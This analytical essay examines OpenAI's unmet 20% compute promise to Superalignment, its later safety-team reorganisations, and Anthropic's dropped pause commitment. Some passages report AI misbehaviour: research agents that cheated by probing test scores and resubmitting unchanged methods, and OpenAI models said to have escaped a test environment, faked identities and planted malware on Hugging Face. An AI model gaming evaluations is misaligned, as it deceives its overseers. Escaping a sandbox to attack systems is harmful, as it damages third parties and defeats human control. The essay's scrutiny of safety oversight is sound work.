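In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in the New Yorker article *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*). Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it had between 1% and 2% of "the company's compute". A researcher on the team said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. The team's researchers believed the company was saving better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this.

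It is tempting to compare 1–2% directly with 20%, as Tech Brew did in its summary of the article. But the promise was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while "the company's compute" more naturally means everything it had while the team existed. If capacity was growing, the second amount is larger. The conversion is:

share of July 2023 stock = share of current capacity × (current capacity ÷ July 2023 stock)

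If OpenAI's capacity had doubled by the time these people had in mind, 1–2% of it would equal 2–4% of the July 2023 stock. For the team's share to equal 5% of that stock, capacity would have had to grow by a factor of 2.5 to 5 within ten months, and for 20%, by a factor of 10 to 20. The team was far short if it was due 20% every year, and probably short if it was due 5%. If most of the computing power was due in the last year, the team was on schedule. If the 1–2% is a count of chips, the old chips make any shortfall worse because they do less work.

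However, it is hard to believe that OpenAI planned to provide most of the computing power in the last year. When Leike complained about the shortage, Murati could have told him that most of it would come later. According to The New Yorker, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI then closed the team more than three years before its planned end.

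Nearly all of this evidence comes from people on one side of the dispute, most of them anonymous. The New Yorker's four sources may also overlap with Fortune's six, so there may be fewer than ten in total. However, some of Kahn's sources spoke to him despite fearing that they would lose their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. The accounts also agree on the main point, though they are two years apart. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how much computing power it allocated to the team each quarter.

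### Why the computing power did not arrive

Sutskever co-led the team and was its sponsor inside the company. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted with other members to fire Altman and delivered the news. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, but did not formally leave the company for another six months. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had even more trouble getting computing power after this. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing to argue successfully for its share.

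One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of computing power from the start. Both accounts can be true, because the team could have always had too little and still had less after November. The New Yorker's reporting gives the dissenting source some support. If the commitment was never realistic, as Murati reportedly said, OpenAI was unlikely to have been meeting it in the autumn of 2023. Leike told the magazine that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that it had served the company's purpose once researchers decided to stay.

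If so, the loss of Sutskever may explain why the refusals became harder to overturn, but not why the team was short of chips when it was led by a co-founder who still had influence. The quarterly budget better explains the early shortage. OpenAI had apparently not set any hardware aside for the team, so it had to compete every three months with groups whose work brought in money.

OpenAI's leaders might also have stopped believing in the research. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. Executives can reasonably prefer that, but Altman and Brockman cited no results from the team to support it. Superalignment had also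 planned from the beginning to run experiments on existing models, which weakens the contrast between its work and the testing they wanted.

Another theory was that OpenAI's management had come to see the risk as exaggerated and cut the team's resources accordingly. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* set out this theory but noted, as evidence against it, that John Schulman, the co-founder who took over Leike's role, thought AI as capable as a person might be possible within two or three years, and that developers might need to slow down if it came early. Altman's views may have been different. Tech Brew reports that Altman told The New Yorker "my vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", but a remark published in 2026 can't show what he thought in 2023.

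In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) considered a more innocent explanation, that the team had become obsolete. He rejected it because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable. This is a good argument about Leike, who resigned in protest, but a weaker one about Sutskever, who had recently tried to remove the chief executive and had other reasons to leave. Salib concluded that OpenAI had either abandoned safety for profit or never meant what it said about the risk. But its leaders could have believed in the risk and still repeatedly chosen to use the chips for products.

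Most of these explanations amount to withdrawal or a promise that nobody planned to fund. This would be a case of measure failure only if someone at OpenAI had reviewed the research and found that it wasn't working, and none of Kahn's sources described such a review.

### What the research achieved

The team did publish results. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) studied whether a weak supervisor can get good work out of a much stronger system, a question from the first part of the plan. Nobody could test this with superintelligence, so the researchers used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superintelligence.

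They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task. The small model then labelled new examples, making plenty of mistakes, and the large model trained on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which showed what it could do with perfect supervision. Their main measure was the "performance gap recovered":

performance gap recovered = (large model with flawed labels − small model) ÷ (large model with correct labels − small model)

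If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 90% with correct labels and 75% with flawed ones, the value is (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and 1 means it did as well with flawed labels as with correct ones.

Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets, a set of chess puzzles and OpenAI's own data on which ChatGPT answers people prefer. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, so it was not simply copying its supervisor's mistakes. A simple addition to the training, a term that encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions, raised the share to nearly 80%.

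Results were poor on the ChatGPT preference data, which is the closest of the three to how companies align models, and no method worked consistently across all the tasks. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept. They also gave two reasons the real problem may be harder. Future models will probably be very good at imitating human errors, whereas GPT-4 had little practice imitating a small model's errors. GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who could already do these tasks, while nobody will have written down how to do superhuman ones.

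*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) later studied the effect in 12 pairs of openly available models and examined whether the gains arise because the two models in each pair know different things. If so, a student with 60% accuracy and a teacher with 70% could produce a model with 75%, and a supervisor that makes the same mistakes as its student would be much less useful.

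The December 2023 paper appeared five months after the announcement and reported a promising partial result, so there is no null result to explain. One of Kahn's sources said that the lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Even if the team had found nothing, that would be weak evidence against the programme under the delivery formula, because the programme got so little of its promised resources and ran for less than a quarter of its planned time.

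### Automated alignment researchers in 2026

Anthropic, a rival AI company, has since run a better test of the plan's central idea. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave the weak-to-strong problem itself to AI agents. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in another five days. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000.

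The 0.97 result probably overstates how well the agents did, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In one case, agents changed their answer to a single test question and watched the score to learn which answer was right. The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics and coding datasets. But when Wen and colleagues tried another top method on a production-scale Claude model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

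*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) went further. Its agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user and leaks of private information. For all ten, the agents' best method also helped on a benchmark they had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one fault, and their proposals covered seven of the ten. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of their 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope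 that chance would raise its score.

In an experiment close to what OpenAI had in mind, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

These results show that an automated alignment researcher was a sensible goal. AI agents can already do useful alignment research cheaply when a computer can score the outcome. But OpenAI's plan began with tasks that people find hard to evaluate, which both studies deliberately avoided. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automation is most dangerous for such tasks. Even if the agents are not sabotaging the work, their research could contain systematic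 errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident in a system that is not aligned. Good benchmark scores don't rule this out, because the errors would be in work that can't be scored reliably.

The 2026 results also cannot show that Superalignment would have succeeded with its full 20%. The agents ran on models far stronger than any that existed in 2023, and giving one team more chips would not have produced those models sooner. Better models may have mattered more than the missing computing power. If so, it would have made sense to save most of the 20% for the last two years of the plan, when agents could make good use of it, but OpenAI no longer had a Superalignment team by then.

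### The verdict

The evidence best fits non-delivery followed by withdrawal. The team very likely received only a small part of the computing power that a reasonable reader of the announcement would have expected. The reason is less certain. The shortage probably began before November 2023 and grew worse once Sutskever could no longer argue the team's case, but this sequence comes from a handful of anonymous people who did not fully agree. Measure failure has almost no support, although the hardest part of the plan remains untested.

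OpenAI disbanded the team openly but never announced that the 20% promise had lapsed. Instead, it restated the promise for a wider group of recipients, which is closer to a silent revision than an open one. The four years run until July 2027, so the company could still claim to have kept its word by counting safety work across all its teams. The finding of non-delivery would be weaker if allocation records showed that the team received, in its first year, about 5% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. An internal review from before May 2024 that judged the research unproductive would make it a serious possibility that the measure itself failed.

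## OpenAI's later reorganisations of safety teams

After closing Superalignment, OpenAI split up two more safety teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. AGI Readiness had studied how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denies disbanding it. Moving people to other teams does not necessarily end their work, though critics tend to count each of these changes as a lost safeguard.

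One can judge what a reorganisation changed by comparing six things before and after it: the safety tasks, who is named as responsible for them, how many staff do them, their budget, how easily the person in charge can reach the company's leadership, and whether that person can delay a release. Losses in the last two are the easiest to miss, because the same staff may still run the same tests but have nobody senior enough to act on a bad result.

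### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In a message to colleagues, published by the Obsolete Newsletter, Brundage said that his team's economics group would move under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and that the other staff would go to various teams. He was also helping to hand some projects to Mission Alignment, which Joshua Achiam was then setting up.

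The economics research kept a team and came under a senior leader, which makes it a clear case of replacement. No single person or team was responsible for the rest of the work any longer. Brundage did not name a successor to his role as adviser on readiness, which had included telling executives and the board where OpenAI fell short.

Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He did not suggest that the team's work had failed. He left partly because the company's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, but he also welcomed its growing investment in safety. The newsletter's author suspected that executives had not been listening, which is possible, but Brundage did not say so.

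### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness, later described its closure under oath. Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness on 7 May 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, alleged that they had abandoned the company's charitable mission to enrich insiders.

According to the court report in Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, Campbell said the team had worried particularly about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI capability. OpenAI told its members at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving the team, and let them look for other jobs in the company. Campbell saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted, so she left. She testified that it would be "difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work".

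Campbell testified for the side suing OpenAI, but she knew first-hand which jobs were open to her. Her account shows why an offer of reassignment is weak evidence that a function survived, since a company can keep every employee who wants to stay and still drop their work. Her testimony is less reliable on dates. According to the court report, she learned at the end of 2024 that Superalignment would also close, but OpenAI had already disbanded it that May.

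Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that developing commercial AI products takes computing power of the kind OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft, but maintained that this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her concession helps OpenAI explain why it needed commercial money, but is irrelevant to whether anyone took over her team's work.

OpenAI won the case on 18 May because the jury found that Musk had filed too late. He had claimed breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the jury took less than two hours to decide, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The judge had earlier told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s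 Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reported. The verdict is therefore not a finding for or against OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams.

### Mission Alignment

Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead Mission Alignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes the team as Superalignment's successor, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the news of the closure, says the team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Superalignment did technical research and was much larger than Mission Alignment, which had seven people when it closed. Superalignment had also ended four months before Mission Alignment started, and responsibility for alignment research had gone to John Schulman, who left for Anthropic in August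 2024.

Mission Alignment inherited some projects from AGI Readiness, and those projects went through a second reorganisation within about 16 months. If each move preserved three-quarters of a team's projects, which is an invented figure but not a pessimistic one, only 56% would survive both. Each move would still look mostly successful on its own.

When OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, it moved the staff to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". The company called the change routine and said the staff would do similar work, but did not specify where, according to *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news. Achiam, the only person publicly named as responsible for the team's work, had left OpenAI by early July 2026. His departure brings this case closer to quiet abandonment than the closure of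 AGI Readiness, but it is hard to be sure, because promoting a mission is such a vague task that OpenAI could say any manager was doing it.

### The dispute over Preparedness

The Preparedness team had a more definite job. OpenAI set it up in December 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its models, including their use in cyberattacks and making biological weapons. The company's Preparedness Framework, a frontier safety framework, sets the rules for this work.

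The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models under evaluation had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Separate senior staff in existing teams became responsible for biological risk and cyber risk, according to the summary in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

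"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson replied on 18 August, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget printed the denial with a correction, apologising for its original story and saying that the only change to the team was Dylan Scandinaro's departure as head of preparedness. The Next Web also printed the denial but left its article unchanged beneath it. It admitted that it should have asked for comment first and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

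Both sides agree that separate leaders now handle separate kinds of risk. They disagree about whether those leaders and their staff are still a team, and OpenAI could truthfully say yes if the group shares a name and a boss.

The arrangement may not have been new, since an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that preparedness work was already spread across multiple teams. OpenAI may have brought the work back together and then split it again, or July 2026 may have changed less than reported. The name, at least, was still in use that May, when Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, testified that about 200 people worked on safety and listed a preparedness team among their groups.

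| What to compare | Before the reported closure | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Assessing dangerous capabilities and designing safeguards | OpenAI still assesses models and is rewriting its rules |
| Named owner | Dylan Scandinaro | Subject leaders under Saachi Jain |
| Staff | Number unknown | Number unknown, but nobody appears to have lost a job |
| Budget | Unknown | Unknown, apart from new spending on monitoring |
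| Access to leadership | Through Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, until July | Through Jain and Mia Glaese, who runs both research and safety |
| Power to delay a release | A staff committee judged which safeguards a model needed | Unclear who decided to slow a model in August |

The best evidence that the function survived is that OpenAI kept assessing models. In early August it slowed work on its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time the company had given any model that rating. A model at this level can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two weeks before OpenAI announced the rating, The Next Web had asked whether anyone at the company would still have the standing to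 announce such a finding.

But that assessment began within days of the reported closure, so people who had learned the job in the old team may have done most of it. A similar judgement in a year's time, about a different kind of risk, would be stronger evidence that the function had survived the closure.

The budget evidence is also ambiguous. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing power needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That is a lot for a company supposedly losing interest in safety, but it is used to monitor models rather than to decide whether to release them.

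### Who could stop a release

By April 2025 OpenAI had moved all safety governance to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, so it is doubtful that the Preparedness team decided when a model had become too dangerous under the old structure, as The Next Web assumed. The spokesperson told Obsolete that the group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, was in charge of judging which safeguards a model needed. Chairs served for one year, and OpenAI did not name the group's members in its updated framework. Losing Preparedness as a separate team might therefore matter less than who sits on this committee and whether executives follow its advice.

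OpenAI's executives may not always have respected the authority of an earlier safety board. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the internal board that reviewed new models. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati answered "no" when asked whether Altman was telling the truth. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman more generally whether he had misled people he did business with, Altman said he did not think so. If Murati is right, a review board could lose its authority over a particular release even if its members and written powers stayed the same.

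A team can also do less without closing, so tracking only whether it exists would miss such changes. In April 2025, while OpenAI's Preparedness team was still open, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI called that description unfair and said its practices remained rigorous. It published a new version of its framework the same month. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad to see the framework updated but objected that the company had dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had been given extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering.

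Preparedness had also lost leaders before. OpenAI moved its head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024 without announcing it. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person there in a safety role with any power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team, and outsiders learned of it weeks later from LinkedIn. Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026, led the team for about five months, and now works on the implications of AI that improves itself.

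### The departures of 2026

Scandinaro changed jobs as several other safety leaders were leaving. Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left in July, and so did Agarwal. Achiam had already left by then, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, followed after less than a year in the job.

People close to OpenAI explain the exits differently. One source in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* called the wider departures a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders before the company's IPO. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* cites a Financial Times source who described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff that the company was not focused enough.

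The departures are weak evidence that OpenAI singled out safety. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left by August, including the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. Still, Heidecke and Agarwal left, and Scandinaro moved to another job, within a few weeks of each other. All three had overseen parts of the company's risk assessment, so whatever the reasons, OpenAI's safety work lost experience and internal standing at several levels at once. That matters because much can depend on one well-placed person, as it did with Superalignment.

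### One team or many

OpenAI defends the new structure as an improvement. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in July that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products. Brockman said that advances in the technology required stronger safeguards and that the restructuring would bring safety, security and model development closer together.

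The case for placing safety specialists alongside engineers is reasonable. A specialist in cyberattacks who works with them can notice a problem during training, when it is easier to fix. A separate team may see the model only shortly before launch, and its warnings may go into a report that nobody acts on.

Preparedness's recent history gives the argument some support. The Hugging Face breakout went undetected for months, and the team existed throughout. If OpenAI's leaders changed the structure because it had missed the breakout, the change was partly a response to a failed measure. But OpenAI also called the change "streamlining" ahead of its share sale, and Altman had been telling staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Those reasons are unrelated to how well the team assessed risks.

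A single team has someone who is answerable for the whole assessment and someone who sees risks that span several subjects, which are hard to reproduce with separate teams. In the Hugging Face attack, models coordinated with each other, faked identities and planted malware. A cyber specialist might assess the malware while a specialist in self-improving AI assesses the coordination, and each could reasonably judge their own part manageable, so someone also has to assess how dangerous the combination is.

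Critics of the July merger argue that a safety team inside a research division has less power to delay a product. Jain oversees all the subject leaders, so one person at OpenAI could consider their subjects together. However, the safety teams now report to Glaese, who is also responsible for research. If Jain wanted to hold back a model, she might have to persuade Glaese, whose researchers had built it.

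Experience elsewhere does little to settle the argument. The Next Web wrote that many security organisations have spread their specialists among engineering teams and called it an improvement, but it named none and gave no results. Peters and Hogwood's counts of federal reorganisations show that public bodies often have successors, but not whether the successors did the job as well. The most useful comparison would be of how many serious problems were caught before release at companies that centralised safety work and at similar companies that spread it out.

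OpenAI has since added points at which somebody could stop a model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, set out OpenAI's safeguards from training to public release. These are signs that OpenAI's safety function is growing, at least on paper. The value of these checks depends on who reads the documentation and whether that person can reject it.

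Four kinds of records would go a long way towards settling whether Preparedness survived in more than name:

- how many people did its work in June 2026 and how many do it now
- who signed the Astra assessment, and whether anyone considered its cyber and self-improvement risks together
- who chairs the Safety Advisory Group, and how often executives overrule it
- whether a safety leader has delayed a release that the research division wanted to go ahead

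The Next Web's simpler test is whether OpenAI announces its next pause or somebody else discovers it. The result would reveal something about the company's openness, but a company can announce a pause that its chief executive ordered for commercial reasons. A delay that a safety leader imposed over the product teams' objections would be much better evidence. Outsiders may struggle to learn of such a delay, since even people inside the company have found its safety work hard to follow. A former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised."

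## Anthropic's pledge to pause development

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework from any company, on 19 September 2023. The policy included a commitment to pause development. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pause commitment, which it had never had to use.

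The original policy worked in four steps.

1. Anthropic described dangerous capabilities that a future model might have, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Each description was a capability threshold.
2. It matched each threshold with a set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL.
3. It tested its models regularly to see how close they were to the next threshold.
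4. If a model was going to cross a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause.

ASL-3 applied to models that could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It called for stronger barriers against misuse and tighter security around the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's restrictions. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to work out the details later. It had therefore promised to pause development unless it met standards it hadn't yet written.

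### How the wording changed

| Version | Date | Promise to pause | When Anthropic could relax its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | In an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Same | When a rival reaches a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Same, with a narrower security standard | Same as 2.0 |
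| 3.0 | February 2026 | None, except in two situations that depend on competitors | No general promise left to relax |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Same as 3.0, with a note that Anthropic remains free to pause | Same as 3.0 |

The escape clause widened a great deal between the first two versions, both of which Williams and Freund quote. In version 1.0, the example of an extreme emergency was "a clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, at a time when AI could help to prevent it. Version 2.0 required neither malice nor an imminent catastrophe. Another developer only had to be "on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds with weaker safeguards, which could easily happen in an ordinary year in a competitive industry. In exchange, Anthropic said it would invest significantly in making the case for US government action.

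Some small lapses also preceded version 2.0. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. One remedy was to lengthen the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

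In March 2025, with version 2.1, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. Keeping the promise would have required the company to start defining the levels it had left undefined.

Anthropic made the next change in May 2025, just before it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The opening of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic amended a footnote to narrow the range of thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a government's control. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

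Anthropic said it narrowed the standard because the weapons threat at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and because few employees could steal one. This is plausible, but the change came days before the company had to meet the standard, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have met the earlier version.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

| Part of the policy | Change | Detail |
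|---|---|---|
| Pause commitment | Removed | Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause whenever it can't keep risk acceptable |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Moved | Now a recommendation for the whole industry |
| Threshold for AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Removed | A duty to explain in writing how Anthropic had controlled the risk went with it |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Kept | Anthropic promises to maintain them whatever its rivals do |
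| Annual outside review | Kept | Covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether risk fell |
| Risk Reports | Added | An assessment of overall risk every three to six months |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Added | Public goals with target dates, which Anthropic grades itself |
| Commitments about competitors | Added | Anthropic may have to delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals are careful |

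Zhu writes that Anthropic "relocated" the higher security standard, which is Security Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. This standard would protect model weights against theft by governments.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the researcher threshold, but added that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later, when Anthropic was close to crossing it. The change saved Anthropic little effort, since it had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage Anthropic's work, which covered much of the same material.

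A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic must explain in the report why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve the report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors are creating the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

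What remains of the pause is in the commitments about competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists two situations in which the company will delay development if necessary. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic must match them.

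Neither situation looks likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that US companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a long lead would be hard to find. A single careless competitor would rule out the other situation. Anthropic has not promised to delay anything in a close race that includes a careless company, which is the case people worry about most.

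### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic gave its reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a longer defence in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Their central argument is about a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain by acting together but each loses by acting alone.

1. The public is exposed to the total risk from all AI developers, not just the risk from one.
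2. If a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones carry on. They set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do leading safety research and influence policy.
3. Regulation could slow everyone at once, but governments have not introduced it.
4. A promise to pause alone could therefore leave the world less safe.

They added that a single company can't meet some of the higher standards, and that the old thresholds gave Anthropic a reason not to admit when it had crossed one.

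Let *a* be the risk that Anthropic's own development adds, *b* the extra risk from rivals if Anthropic falls behind, and *s* the risk that a pause removes by alarming other people into action. A pause by Anthropic alone makes the world safer if *a* + *s* is greater than *b*. For example, if *a* is 2 points and *b* is 3, the pause makes the world safer only if *s* is more than 1 point. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for any of the three.

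Critics dispute all of them. One replied to Karnofsky that "careful" is not a permanent trait of a company. A developer that drops its restraints to keep up with a reckless one has become less careful, so less is lost when it falls behind, and *b* is smaller than Anthropic assumes. Another argued that having even one company that must prove its models are safe is valuable, because if none does, releasing models without proof becomes normal.

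*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by a writer who follows the industry closely, argues that *a* is larger than it looks. Anthropic says it leads a "race to the top", in which its good practices spread to competitors that want to attract the same staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race by racing to build superintelligence itself. He points out that Amodei accepts that a company in second place can still set an example, though with less effect.

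The disagreement over *s* is harder to settle. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted others to act. Karnofsky thinks that in the present political climate, a pause would instead make Anthropic look deluded and make it easier for its competitors to raise money and recruit staff. He also argues that a company has more influence if it is at the front of the race when it proposes a slowdown. Neither side has much evidence, because no leading company has made a long pause of this kind.

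### Regulation, impossible standards and honesty

Anthropic had hoped that when its models crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments to act, but it reports that politicians came to care more about competitiveness and growth, and that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests on biological weapons, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

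This is a weakness in the original plan, of the kind that supporters can learn about only by trying it. But that does not mean Anthropic had to take the politics as given. Williams and Freund argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for strong rules, and that it has done less than its own reasoning called for. One of Karnofsky's critics wanted Amodei to tell the public plainly that a pause was possible and desirable. Another asked how the missing regulation differed from the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, under which developers should proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

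Amodei has since moved somewhat closer to the position of the first of these critics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined US legislation including speed limits on self-improving AI, but still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

On whether the standards were impossible to meet, Anthropic quotes a RAND report's statement that Security Level 5, which should stop the most capable attackers in the world, is "currently not possible" and probably needs help from national security agencies. But Anthropic's own recommendations call for only roughly Level 4, even at its most dangerous threshold. Level 4 is still very demanding. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the model weights from governments within the two years or so that he thought Anthropic might have, unless it paused for perhaps several years or severely restricted its models. This is a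 strong reason to think that keeping the pledge would have required a large sacrifice, but companies make pause commitments for exactly the case where safeguards aren't ready in time.

The argument about honesty is more persuasive. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold could stop the company's main business for years, the people assessing it will be under pressure to find that it hasn't. Karnofsky thought the old rules had begun to distort Anthropic's risk assessment in this way. Williams and Freund add that the escape clause would not have solved the problem, because Anthropic would have had an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small in order to use it.

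They at first reacted badly to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They still wanted firmer promises that Anthropic could keep, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain level.

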